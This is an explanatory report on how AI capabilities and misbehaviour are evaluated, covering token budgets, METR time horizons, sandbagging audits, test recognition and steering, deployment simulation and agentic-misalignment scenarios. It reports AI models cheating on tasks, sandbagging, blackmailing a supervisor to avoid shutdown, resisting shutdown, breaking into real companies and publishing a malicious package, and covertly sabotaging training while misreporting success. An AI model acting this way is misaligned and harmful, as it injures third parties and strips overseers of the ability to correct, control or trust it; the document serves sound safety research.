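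More computation doesn't always help. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, scores rose by only 0.3 points when the budget went from 16,000 tokens to 10 million. Scores also rose by 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, but the usual budget there was already 16 million tokens and the researchers did not quite double it. A model that runs out of tokens would not necessarily succeed with more. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model hit the limit on about 81 percent of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a hacking benchmark, yet a much larger budget barely improved its success rate.

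The largest recent gains are in hacking. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates the length of hacking task, in expert working time, that a model completes 80 percent of the time. For the most capable models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from about 2 hours to about 14. That is a sevenfold increase, while the alert margin in the earlier example allowed for a factor of 1.5. The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, since the longest task in the suite in May took an estimated 12 hours. But AISI also tested models on a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, and none completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

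Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed token budget first cuts off the longest tasks, which only the best models could have finished. AISI found that the growth trend over the past year was about 60 percent steeper with the larger budget. An evaluator who holds the budget constant to keep results comparable will therefore tend to understate both the ability of the newest models and the speed of progress. The evaluator has not found the model's limit if the score is still rising when the tokens run out, but a score that has levelled off is some evidence of a limit, at least for that scaffold.

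The most forceful method is fine-tuning, in which evaluators train the model further on examples of the task. A single worked example can raise a score by 10 percentage points, even when the model was not deliberately underperforming.

### When a test runs out of hard tasks

A test suite is saturated when the best models solve nearly everything in it. From then on, a better model can't score noticeably higher, so the suite stops giving warning.

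The most widely quoted measure of what AI agents can do, METR's 50 percent time horizon, has this problem. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which a model succeeds half the time. To estimate it, METR fits a curve to the model's results on many tasks:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the model's horizon, and b sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that probability is one half.

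The curve assumes that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found it roughly right except between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly any harder. Raising a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

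Evaluators need tasks that the model fails in order to estimate h. Suppose b is 1 and the hardest part of a suite is ten tasks of 10 hours each. A model with a horizon of 100 hours would have about a 91 percent chance of solving each task and a 39 percent chance of solving all ten. A model with a horizon of 1,000 hours would have about a 91 percent chance of solving all ten. A perfect result is a little over twice as likely with the longer horizon, so it is weak evidence about a tenfold difference in ability.

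As of May 2026, AISI's hacking suite contained only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all six every time, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* AISI limited the model to 2.5 million tokens per task. Without the limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a time horizon. AISI kept the limit partly for that reason, but acknowledged that it understates what the models can do.

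METR (2026) met a further difficulty in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimated horizon depends heavily on how METR scores such attempts:

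| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR's standard method counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, and nobody knows whether that is true. Counting the attempt as a success credits the model with a skill it didn't use. Discarding such attempts left METR without data on several of the long tasks where it most needed them, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work. The standard method makes sense for comparing models because it gives no credit for cheating, but it produces the lowest of the three estimates, so it is the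 least cautious choice for a safety decision.

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. Instead, it used other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) likewise placed Sol below the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement. These judgements may well be right, but evaluators test a new model partly to find out whether it has departed from the trend, so they can't use the trend to rule that out.

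Evaluators can write harder tasks, but a new suite can also change the results for old models. When METR (2026) changed its tasks and testing software in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. By then METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. Tasks like this leave plenty of room to measure improvement, but people have to judge the answers.

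Some critics think the horizons are too high. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that models manage much shorter tasks in real research, which is messier than a benchmark. If he is right, a long horizon is a lower bound only for tasks like those in the suite, which have clear instructions and an answer a computer can check. That would be more reassuring about automated research than about hacking, where an attacker can often check whether a step has worked.

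### When the model holds back

Sandbagging is when a model deliberately performs worse on a test than it could and conceals that it is doing so. A model that refuses a task may also be withholding an ability, but a tester can see the refusal in the transcript. A model may also score low because it can't do the task. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report on industry practice, lists separating refusals from real limits as one way to make comparisons between models more accurate.

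Sandbagging is hard to tell from inability because both can produce ordinary-looking wrong answers. A model could also learn to underperform without planning to deceive anyone. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this might happen if developers train a model to stop refusing explicitly and it learns to give poor answers instead. A botched attempt to remove dangerous knowledge could have a similar effect.

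Taylor and colleagues set two teams at AISI against each other to find out whether testers could catch a sandbagging model. The red team prepared five models. It trained two of them to underperform unless the prompt contained a particular trigger, or password, which let the researchers confirm that the ability was still there. The other three were harmless decoys. The blue team had to work out which models were underperforming and on which tests, with a small, trusted model for comparison. (Greenblatt and colleagues had used password-locked models in 2024 and found that training on a few examples could unlock them.)

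Cedar, one of the two sandbagging models, was a large version of Meta's Llama that imitated a much smaller version on most of the tests. The other, Oak, deliberately underperformed only on hacking challenges. Among the decoys, Baobab overused double negatives and Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning. Yew was the small Llama model with added layers that did nothing except make it look bigger.

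In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly. It concluded that only Cedar was fit to deploy, and it put the chance that Yew was sandbagging at 95 percent, although Yew scored low because it lacked the ability to do better. The blue team probably exaggerated its confidence, because to win it had to assign a probability of at least 90 percent to a model that was sandbagging, but it still suspected the wrong models.

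Reading transcripts failed because Cedar had learned to make the same mistakes as a weaker model. Prompting failed because many prompts, including seemingly irrelevant ones, raised the harmless models' scores just as much. The team had more success with probes, simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The probes correctly flagged Cedar, but the double negatives also triggered them in Baobab, and the team did not trust them enough to rely on them.

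For the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It fine-tuned them on a single correct answer to a test question, taken from a stronger model. Cedar's scores jumped, and the team concluded that it had been holding back. The team also cleared Maple, but it dropped its earlier suspicion of Oak and judged two of the five models correctly. It had run out of time to try the method on the hacking challenges, where the researchers later found it would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points. Training on other tests did not expose Oak, because Oak wasn't holding back on them. Training the models not to refuse did not improve any of them.

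Fine-tuning on one example restored full performance in both sandbagging models, but it also raised some harmless models' scores by 10 points, so an increase doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. The higher score may be enough for setting safeguards, since the developer can act on it whatever caused the lower one. But AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* points out that sandbagging could be a sign of other deceptive behaviour, so evaluators would still want to know that it had happened. Outside testers also often lack the access needed to train a model.

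The game shows that a model can underperform without experienced testers noticing. It provides little evidence of how often they would miss a real case. The final game had only two sandbagging models, both built from the same Llama model, and the red team had directly trained them to underperform. A model that had to work out for itself when to underperform might reveal this in its reasoning. In an easier trial game, the red team made its sandbagging models less carefully, and the blue team caught one of the two by reading transcripts, with no false alarms. However, Taylor and colleagues warn that a real sandbagging model might resist elicitation in ways that a password-locked one doesn't.

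### From a low score to a claim of safety

Developers rely on low scores all the same. In one practice that the Frontier Model Forum describes, a developer checks whether a new model scores consistently lower on biology tests than a model already judged safe enough to release. The argument from a low score to safety has five premises, each of which needs its own support:

1. The harm requires the ability that the test measures. Experts can support this by identifying a step that attackers could not manage without help, and evaluators can check it by simulating a larger part of the attack.
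2. The test works and contains tasks hard enough to reveal the ability. Evaluators can read the failed runs to look for broken tasks, and show that stronger models still get higher scores.
3. The evaluators have drawn out as much of the ability as anyone using the model could. The best support is a score that stays flat across larger budgets, different scaffolds and fine-tuning.
4. The model did not hold back. Fine-tuning on correct answers helps here too, along with evidence from the model's reasoning and internal activity.
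5. The ability will not grow much after the test. New tools or further training can increase it, so evaluators need to repeat the test and leave a margin.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that failing to find a capability is not, on its own, strong evidence that the model lacks it. This is right for a single test with little elicitation, like the one on which GPT-4 Turbo scored 5 percent. It is less convincing when a model still fails easy questions after fine-tuning and with a very large budget. Such a model could have a hidden ability to do the far harder task, but that would be surprising. The evidence gets stronger as evaluators try harder and as the model falls further short, though it never becomes proof.

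When the worry is misuse, evaluators need to find only the capabilities an attacker could find, and they can have advantages over attackers. A developer can let them fine-tune the model, show them its full reasoning and give them a version that doesn't refuse, whereas an ordinary criminal would have to get round the refusals first. OpenAI, for instance, gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw chain of thought and to a "railfree" version of the model, presumably one with fewer safeguards.

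Barnett and Thiergart accept this reply in principle but think current evaluations don't meet its conditions. The reply holds if the evaluators have thought of the ways an attacker might use the model, are better than the attacker at drawing out its abilities, and have access that the attacker can't get. If the developer publishes the model's weights or someone steals them, attackers can fine-tune the model too. A state may have more money and expertise than the evaluators. The advantage can also shrink with time, because what only a well-funded institute can afford today may be cheap in a year or two.

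The reply is much weaker when the danger is that a model will act on its own, because the evaluators then have to be better than the model at finding uses for its abilities. Fine-tuning can bring out a skill that people know how to demonstrate, but if a model could discover a kind of attack no human has thought of, the evaluators would have no correct examples to train it on.

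## Models that recognise they are being tested

Giving a model more computation or fine-tuning it helps evaluators find out what it can do, but doesn't show whether it behaves the same way outside a test. A model that can tell tests from real use might behave well only in tests. Evaluation awareness is a model's judgement, right or wrong, that it is being tested.

Researchers studying whether models recognise tests measure three things: whether a model can tell a test from real use, whether it mentions the test in its chain of thought (the text in which it reasons before it answers or acts), and whether it behaves differently as a result. Only a change in behaviour distorts a test result, and it is the hardest of the three to measure.

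### Recognising a test and mentioning it

The simplest way to measure recognition is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test. Needham and colleagues made the first broad measurement of this kind in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They asked models to distinguish tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from 61 datasets. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92. The score is the probability of rating a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5.

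By 2026, recognition was close to perfect on many standard tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 classify transcripts of its own work as tests or real use. It identified at least 98.9 percent of the transcripts from every group of tests, and mistook 5.4 percent of real ChatGPT conversations for tests. It seems to have relied mostly on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. Many of the false alarms came from people who wanted help with school assignments or were trying out the model themselves.

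A model that recognises a test when asked may not have thought about being tested while it was working. So Williams and colleagues also had a second model search GPT-5.2's chain of thought for remarks about being in an alignment test and for metagaming, a broader category that covers any reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model.

| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test when asked | Mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
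|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (software engineering) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

The same model can appear almost unaware or almost fully aware that it is being tested, depending on whether an evaluator reports what it mentions unprompted or what it answers when asked. In the reward-hacking tests, GPT-5.2 recognised every transcript as a test when asked but mentioned an alignment test in only about one in 80.

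Researchers can also look for recognition in a model's internal activity. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) recorded the activity of six models with public weights on 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair was written as if for a real user and the other as if for an AI evaluator, and the average difference in activity between the two served as a probe. At the best layer of every model, the probe separated real chats from the prompts of an honesty test with a score above 0.7. Yet a judge model found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9 percent of each model's responses to the honesty test, and the probe barely helped predict which responses would show such signs. The probe may partly have picked up other differences between chats and test prompts. Even so, a chain of thought that never mentions a test is weak evidence that the model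 has not recognised one.

Training can make a model mention tests more often. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the rate of such mentions rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent during an experimental OpenAI training run.

The figures for 2026 have moved in both directions. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reported significantly more mentions of being tested than in earlier models, but only modest effects on behaviour. According to the news site Forkast, Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned alignment tests in 16 percent of samples, down from 43 percent for a version of GPT-5.5. Sol could have recognised fewer tests, or mentioned fewer of those it recognised. The second explanation is plausible because Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes recognised a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

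### Suppressing the recognition

To find out whether recognition changes behaviour, researchers can try to suppress it and run the same test again. The usual method is steering. Let v be the average difference between a model's internal activity on prompts that look like real use and on prompts that look like tests. While the model works, the researchers replace its activity a with

a′ = a + αv

where α sets the strength of the push. A positive α pushes the activity towards the pattern for real use, and a negative α pushes it towards the pattern for tests. If a model behaves worse with a positive α than with none, the ordinary test may have made it look too good.

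Researchers can check the method on a model deliberately trained to behave differently in tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to add type hints (notes on what kind of data a piece of code handles) in tests but not in real use. Steering the model towards real use reduced the type hints, as it should if the method works.

Anthropic has used steering to suppress several of its own models' awareness of being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that this sometimes made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more likely to take misaligned actions in honeypots, scenarios that give a model a tempting chance to misbehave. With Claude Opus 4.6, the main effect was a modest rise in cooperation with misuse and with harmful operator instructions. *Evaluation Awareness*, an outside summary of Anthropic's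 work, describes a similar pattern in Claude Mythos Preview, with little change in deception or power-seeking. Even with its awareness suppressed, Mythos Preview misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 did in an ordinary test.

If the two runs differ, altering the model's internal activity altered its behaviour, which is a good reason not to treat the ordinary score as a forecast of real use. But the steered score may not be a better forecast, because the steering vector v is an average over a set of prompts and can include anything else that differs between them. Anthropic raised this problem for Opus 4.6, in a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model may recognise misuse partly by checking whether a request is a test, and it might do the same with real users. If so, steering removes a defence that the model would have in deployment, and the steered test makes it look worse than it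 is.

Strong steering can also damage a model. One model that Heidari and colleagues steered returned empty responses at some settings. Researchers can estimate how much of an effect comes from such damage by steering the model with equal strength in random directions.

When steering doesn't change a model's behaviour, the result is also hard to interpret. With Opus 4.6, steering reduced how often the model mentioned tests but, as thezvi points out, had less effect on unstated awareness. If the model still recognised that it was being tested, the experiment didn't show how it behaves without that recognition.

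A simpler intervention is to insert or delete a remark about a test in the model's chain of thought and let the model continue. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites work by Schoen and colleagues in which such edits changed how often models acted covertly, but also work by Knecht and colleagues, who found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. The two groups studied different models and outcomes, so both findings may be correct.

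### Tests made from real conversations

Evaluators can avoid some of these problems by giving the model fewer clues. In late 2025, OpenAI began building what it called production evaluations out of real ChatGPT conversations. Williams and colleagues developed the approach into deployment simulation, which works in four steps:

1. Take recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
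2. Have the new, unreleased model write the next response.
3. Search the responses for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and count the familiar kinds.
4. After release, count again in real traffic and compare.

GPT-5.2 classified 5.12 percent of these simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.38 percent of real ones. A small difference is expected, because each simulated conversation is a real one with a new last response, and in this comparison the same model wrote that response. The result still shows that the procedure adds no obvious clue that the conversation is a test.

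Williams and colleagues tested whether the simulation predicts what happens after release, using about 1.3 million conversations, GPT-5-series models and 20 kinds of misbehaviour. These included kinds of forbidden content and misaligned actions, such as deceiving users about the use of tools. In 13 cases, the rate of a kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them. OpenAI's standard tests, which use prompts that made earlier models misbehave, were right in 7.

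The simulation predicted exact rates less well. For GPT-5.4, it came closer than a forecast of no change in 11 of 20 categories, but it was no better overall on the statistical measure the researchers had chosen in advance. Nine of the 20 rates had changed by a factor of less than 1.5, so a forecast of no change was already close for those. Among the 11 categories with larger changes, the simulation was closer in 8.

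The method's worst prediction was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. The main cause seems to be a mismatch between the simulated environment and the real one, rather than a change in what users asked. Calculator hacking also provided the best evidence that the method can find new problems. When the researchers applied it retrospectively to GPT-5.1, the first model to show the behaviour, it revealed the problem.

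Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files, networks and other programs. Letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model simulate the tools, with access to the original transcript, a copy of the code and past tool responses. A judge model asked to pick the real transcript from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5 percent of the time, which is close to chance. When the simulator lacked those aids, the judge chose wrongly only 11.6 percent of the time. OpenAI has since used a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

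The approach has two further limits. First, OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally cannot get private conversations. They can use WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, but doing so raised the average error in predicted rates from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Second, ordinary conversations seldom give a model the chance to do something catastrophic, so even a perfect simulation of them would reveal little about dangers that arise only in unusual circumstances. Evaluators still need artificial scenarios to test for those dangers, and models can often recognise such scenarios.

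### Mistaking the real world for a test

A model can also make the opposite mistake and take real systems for part of a test. Anthropic found that this had happened when it searched its own records, after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic began the search on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. Among 141,006 runs in which Claude could have had internet access, Anthropic found six with unauthorised access, which affected three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach had noticed the access.

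All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. An outside company, Irregular, had built the environments. The prompts wrongly said that Claude had no internet access, described the setting as a simulation, and set no limits on where it could look. A misunderstanding between the two companies led to the configuration error that left the machines online.

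Four of the runs involved Claude Opus 4.7, whose fictional target shared a name with a real company's website. The model found and attacked the website, took login credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. In a fifth run, an internal research model lost contact with its target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into another company's application. It stopped once it concluded that the company was real.

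In the sixth run, Claude Mythos 5 found instructions telling a fictional company's new programmers to install a Python package that did not exist. It planned to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and wait for the company to install it. It needed an email address to open an account, so it looked for a phone number and tried to find money to pay for one. It eventually found a free email service that PyPI accepted. The package was online for less than an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used the credentials it collected there to get into the company's database.

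Early in the run, Mythos 5 had written that if this was the real internet, publishing the package would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then reasoned that the setting was staged. It did not recognise the authorities behind the security certificates on its connections, although these were genuine, and it treated the computers' date, 2026, as further proof, although the date was correct. When automated security scanners began installing the package, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

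In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In a September follow-up, it withdrew that judgement and wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on Claude's stated beliefs. By then it had also found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

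The follow-up included experiments on how sincere, or at least how reasonable, the model's belief in a simulation had been. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run separately, and the copies judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real in only about 1 percent of its actions. Part of that gap arises because the copies were asked directly, while the model had not addressed the question in 27 percent of its actions. But in the other 72 percent, it had called the evidence simulated.

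Anthropic also restarted the run just before Mythos 5 committed to the upload, and added stronger signs that the internet was real. The model wrote that its target might be real in 88 percent of these restarts, up from about 11 percent, but it went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned that route only when a line stated outright that the host was on the public internet. A mistaken belief that nothing was real therefore does not fully explain the model's behaviour. If it did, the added evidence should have stopped the model more often.

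The other models' behaviour had different causes. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission. Adding evidence that the company was long established made no difference, but a notice forbidding access cut how often the model acted against the company from about 69 percent of the time to 23 percent. In July, Anthropic had been encouraged that the internal research model decided to stop, but when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time.

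Anthropic found no single cause for Mythos 5's reasoning. One possible cause is that models do much of their training in simulated environments, so they tend to conclude that they are in one when uncertain. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that the setting was fake. Because it was fake, the test can't show whether they would be as reckless in a real setting that they mistook for a fake one.

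### Awareness as a warning sign

Recognising tests is weak evidence that a model is dangerous. Harmless models will also learn what tests look like, and Heidari and colleagues found that models could already distinguish tests from chats to some extent after pre-training alone. But recognition makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring. If a safe model passes a test 98 percent of the time and a dangerous one passes 40 percent of the time, a pass is about 2.5 times as likely from the safe model. If the dangerous model then learns to recognise the test 80 percent of the time, and always behaves well when it does, its pass rate rises to 88 percent. A pass is now only 1.1 times as likely from the safe model, so the test is almost useless for telling the two apart.

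Evaluators can't assume that awareness of being tested makes a model look better. Suspecting a test may make a model behave more carefully than usual when its honesty is being tested, but in a hacking exercise it may lead the model to treat harmful actions as harmless, as Mythos 5 did. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites work by Abdelnabi and Salem in which steering a model's awareness had effects that differed in size and direction between models.

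A model that acts on its awareness of being tested is a much stronger warning sign than one that writes "this looks like a test" and carries on as usual. OpenAI calls it oversight gaming when a model reasons about its grading or monitoring and then acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test result is supposed to mean. OpenAI identifies these cases from the model's chain of thought, so it can miss a model that games oversight without writing down its reasoning.

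Evaluators can decline to draw a conclusion when a model shows high awareness of being tested. According to a statement quoted in gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*, Apollo found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests of Claude Opus 4.6, but the model mentioned being in a test so often that Apollo did not expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further experiments. Apollo therefore gave no formal assessment.

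## Goal-directed behaviour that nobody asked for

Much of the behaviour that should worry evaluators is goal-directed. An agent works towards some end and takes some steps that neither its developer nor its user asked for. In the MJ Rathbun incident, an autonomous agent submitted a change to matplotlib, an open-source library for drawing graphs, and the maintainer rejected it. The agent then published an article attacking him personally, to coerce him into reversing the decision. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes the episode as a real-world warning sign.

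### Six kinds of behaviour

Evaluators use different names for different kinds of this behaviour. The distinction matters because each kind has its own innocent explanation, which evaluators have to rule out before treating the behaviour as a warning.

| Behaviour | What it is | What an observer would see | Innocent explanation to exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task as intended | A program that passes its tests but doesn't work | The instructions seemed to allow the shortcut |
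| Exceeding authorised scope | Acting on systems, data or people outside the agent's permission | Connections to a machine or account that isn't part of the task | Nobody stated the limit, or the agent mistook its target |
| Self-preservation | Acting to prevent its own shutdown, replacement or retraining | A disabled shutdown script, or a threat against the person planning the shutdown | The agent was only trying to finish its task |
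| Resource acquisition | Obtaining money, credentials, computing power or access beyond what its operators authorised | A new account or a saved password that the task doesn't explain | The task needed it |
| Deception | Giving someone false information while holding the correct information | A report that contradicts the log | The model made a mistake |
| Scheming | Covertly pursuing a goal that the developer or user did not intend | Steps that serve an unstated goal, along with steps to hide them | The prompt supplied the goal, and the model was following instructions or playing a part |

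One run can show several of these behaviours. When Claude Mythos 5 looked for a phone number and money so that it could publish its malicious package, it was trying to acquire resources and had also gone well outside the exercise.

A log is usually enough to show that an agent left its authorised scope, but to show deception, an evaluator also has to find out what information the model had. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, point out that a deceiver misleads someone while privately keeping an accurate picture of the facts. A model that reports a failed test as passed may have misread the output. If it describes the failure correctly when someone asks in a neutral setting, a mistake becomes less likely.

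Resource acquisition is easy to see but hard to interpret, because agents often fetch things during ordinary work. A coding agent that downloads a software library nobody mentioned is probably doing its job. An evaluator has more reason to worry if the agent takes more than the task needs or keeps what it took after the task ends. Scheming is the hardest of the six to establish, because the evaluator has to show where the goal came from. A model that lies after a prompt tells it to reach a goal at all costs has still lied, but in pursuit of a goal the prompt gave it.

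Lynch and colleagues distinguish this behaviour from harmful compliance, in which a model does something harmful because a user asked it to. In one of their simulations, GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a fictional founder who was closing his company, and it helped him hide from investors a $35,000 payment to himself. In another run of the same scenario, it discovered what he was doing, passed the facts to the lawyer handling the closure and warned investors, although he had told it to stop taking actions. The second outcome is a warning sign even though many people would approve of it, because a model that overrides its user when it is right about fraud may also do so when it is wrong.

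### How a scenario test works

Evaluators study these behaviours by putting a model in a fictional job with a goal, an obstacle to that goal and an opportunity to remove the obstacle by improper means. A log records what the model does.

The best-known example comes from Anthropic's June 2025 study of agentic misalignment, its term for harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative while working as an agent. In the main scenario, the model had access to a fictional company's email. As Thorstad describes, it could infer from the messages that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 pm. The affair gave the model something to threaten him with if it tried to prevent the shutdown.

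Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a supervisor up to 96 percent of the time in one test scenario, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. In the same scenario, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80 percent and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. Other scenarios in the study involved corporate espionage and murder.

In one variation, the researchers gave the models no explicit goal and wrote in the emails that the replacement system would have the same priorities. Most models still blackmailed the supervisor. Some reasoned that they had served the company well, so shutting them down must be bad for it. Others doubted the emails' description of the replacement. Anthropic thought the cause was probably a mixture of self-preservation, faulty reasoning and suspicion of the set-up, but could not say how much each contributed.

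Apollo Research had used the same basic design in 2024. It reported that five leading models were capable of what it called in-context scheming, such as disabling an oversight mechanism that conflicted with the goal in their prompt.

### What later models did

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the blackmail mainly to a gap in Claude 4's safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations, so it taught the models little about how to behave when using tools on their own. The researchers think Claude treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in such a story might. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

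Training Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar scenarios reduced its average rate of misbehaviour across three scenario tests only from 22 to 15 percent. The rate fell to about 3 percent when the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values. Another set of examples showed the model advising users who faced ethical dilemmas, and included no scenarios like those in the tests. This set worked as well as 28 times as much data resembling the tests, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour.

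Training a model on scenarios like those in a test can remove the warning sign but leave much of the danger. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate was near zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained that way.

Anthropic reports that neither Haiku 4.5 nor any later Claude model has resorted to blackmail in this test. Haiku 4.5 had the same special training as Sonnet 4.5, so its result is weak evidence. The later models did not have this training, so their results are more reassuring, although their pre-training data may have included descriptions of the scenario.

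Lynch and colleagues therefore needed new scenarios to learn much about the models of 2026. In one, the model is the main research agent on a fictional alignment project. The team plans to remove another model's internal representations of introspection, and the agent has objected that this would leave that model unable to say it withdraws its consent. The project leader has overruled the agent and restricted where it can post, but the agent can still edit files that the training run will load. An AI auditor runs the simulation, and a judge model sorts the logs by whether the agent complied, refused, intervened openly or secretly sabotaged the work.

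In the clearest case, Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced the data for the planned change with zeros. The training run seemed to succeed but changed nothing, and Gemini reported that it had completed without errors. It disclosed the replacement only when the project leader asked pointed questions about changes missing from its summary.

Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times covertly and 8 times openly. Among the other 11 models, the judge found one covert intervention in 220 runs, an unauthorised backup that Kimi K2.6 made and did not mention. Open intervention was common. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or altered the work in 13 of its 20 runs and GPT-5.5 did so in 7, but both told the team. Both kinds of intervention are unauthorised, but covert sabotage is a more serious sign because the people in charge do not know about it, so they cannot reverse it or correct the model.

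These counts can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers were looking for failures and refined this scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Another model might have a similar weakness that a slightly different scenario would expose. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote that it might be in a test, which it did more often than any other model. It covertly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, so there is little sign that the suspicion caused the sabotage, but there are too few runs to rule it out.

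### Resisting shutdown

Experiments on shutdown resistance show how much the interpretation of a scenario test can depend on a few words in the prompt. In Palisade's experiment, asking for the next maths problem would trigger a shutdown. According to Thorstad's account, the three most capable of the thirteen models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4) avoided the shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs.

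The Palisade team then told the models to allow the shutdown, which cut the rate to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67 percent after the team added that models should comply even if doing so interfered with their task. It fell to 2 percent when the prompt gave shutdown priority over any other instruction.

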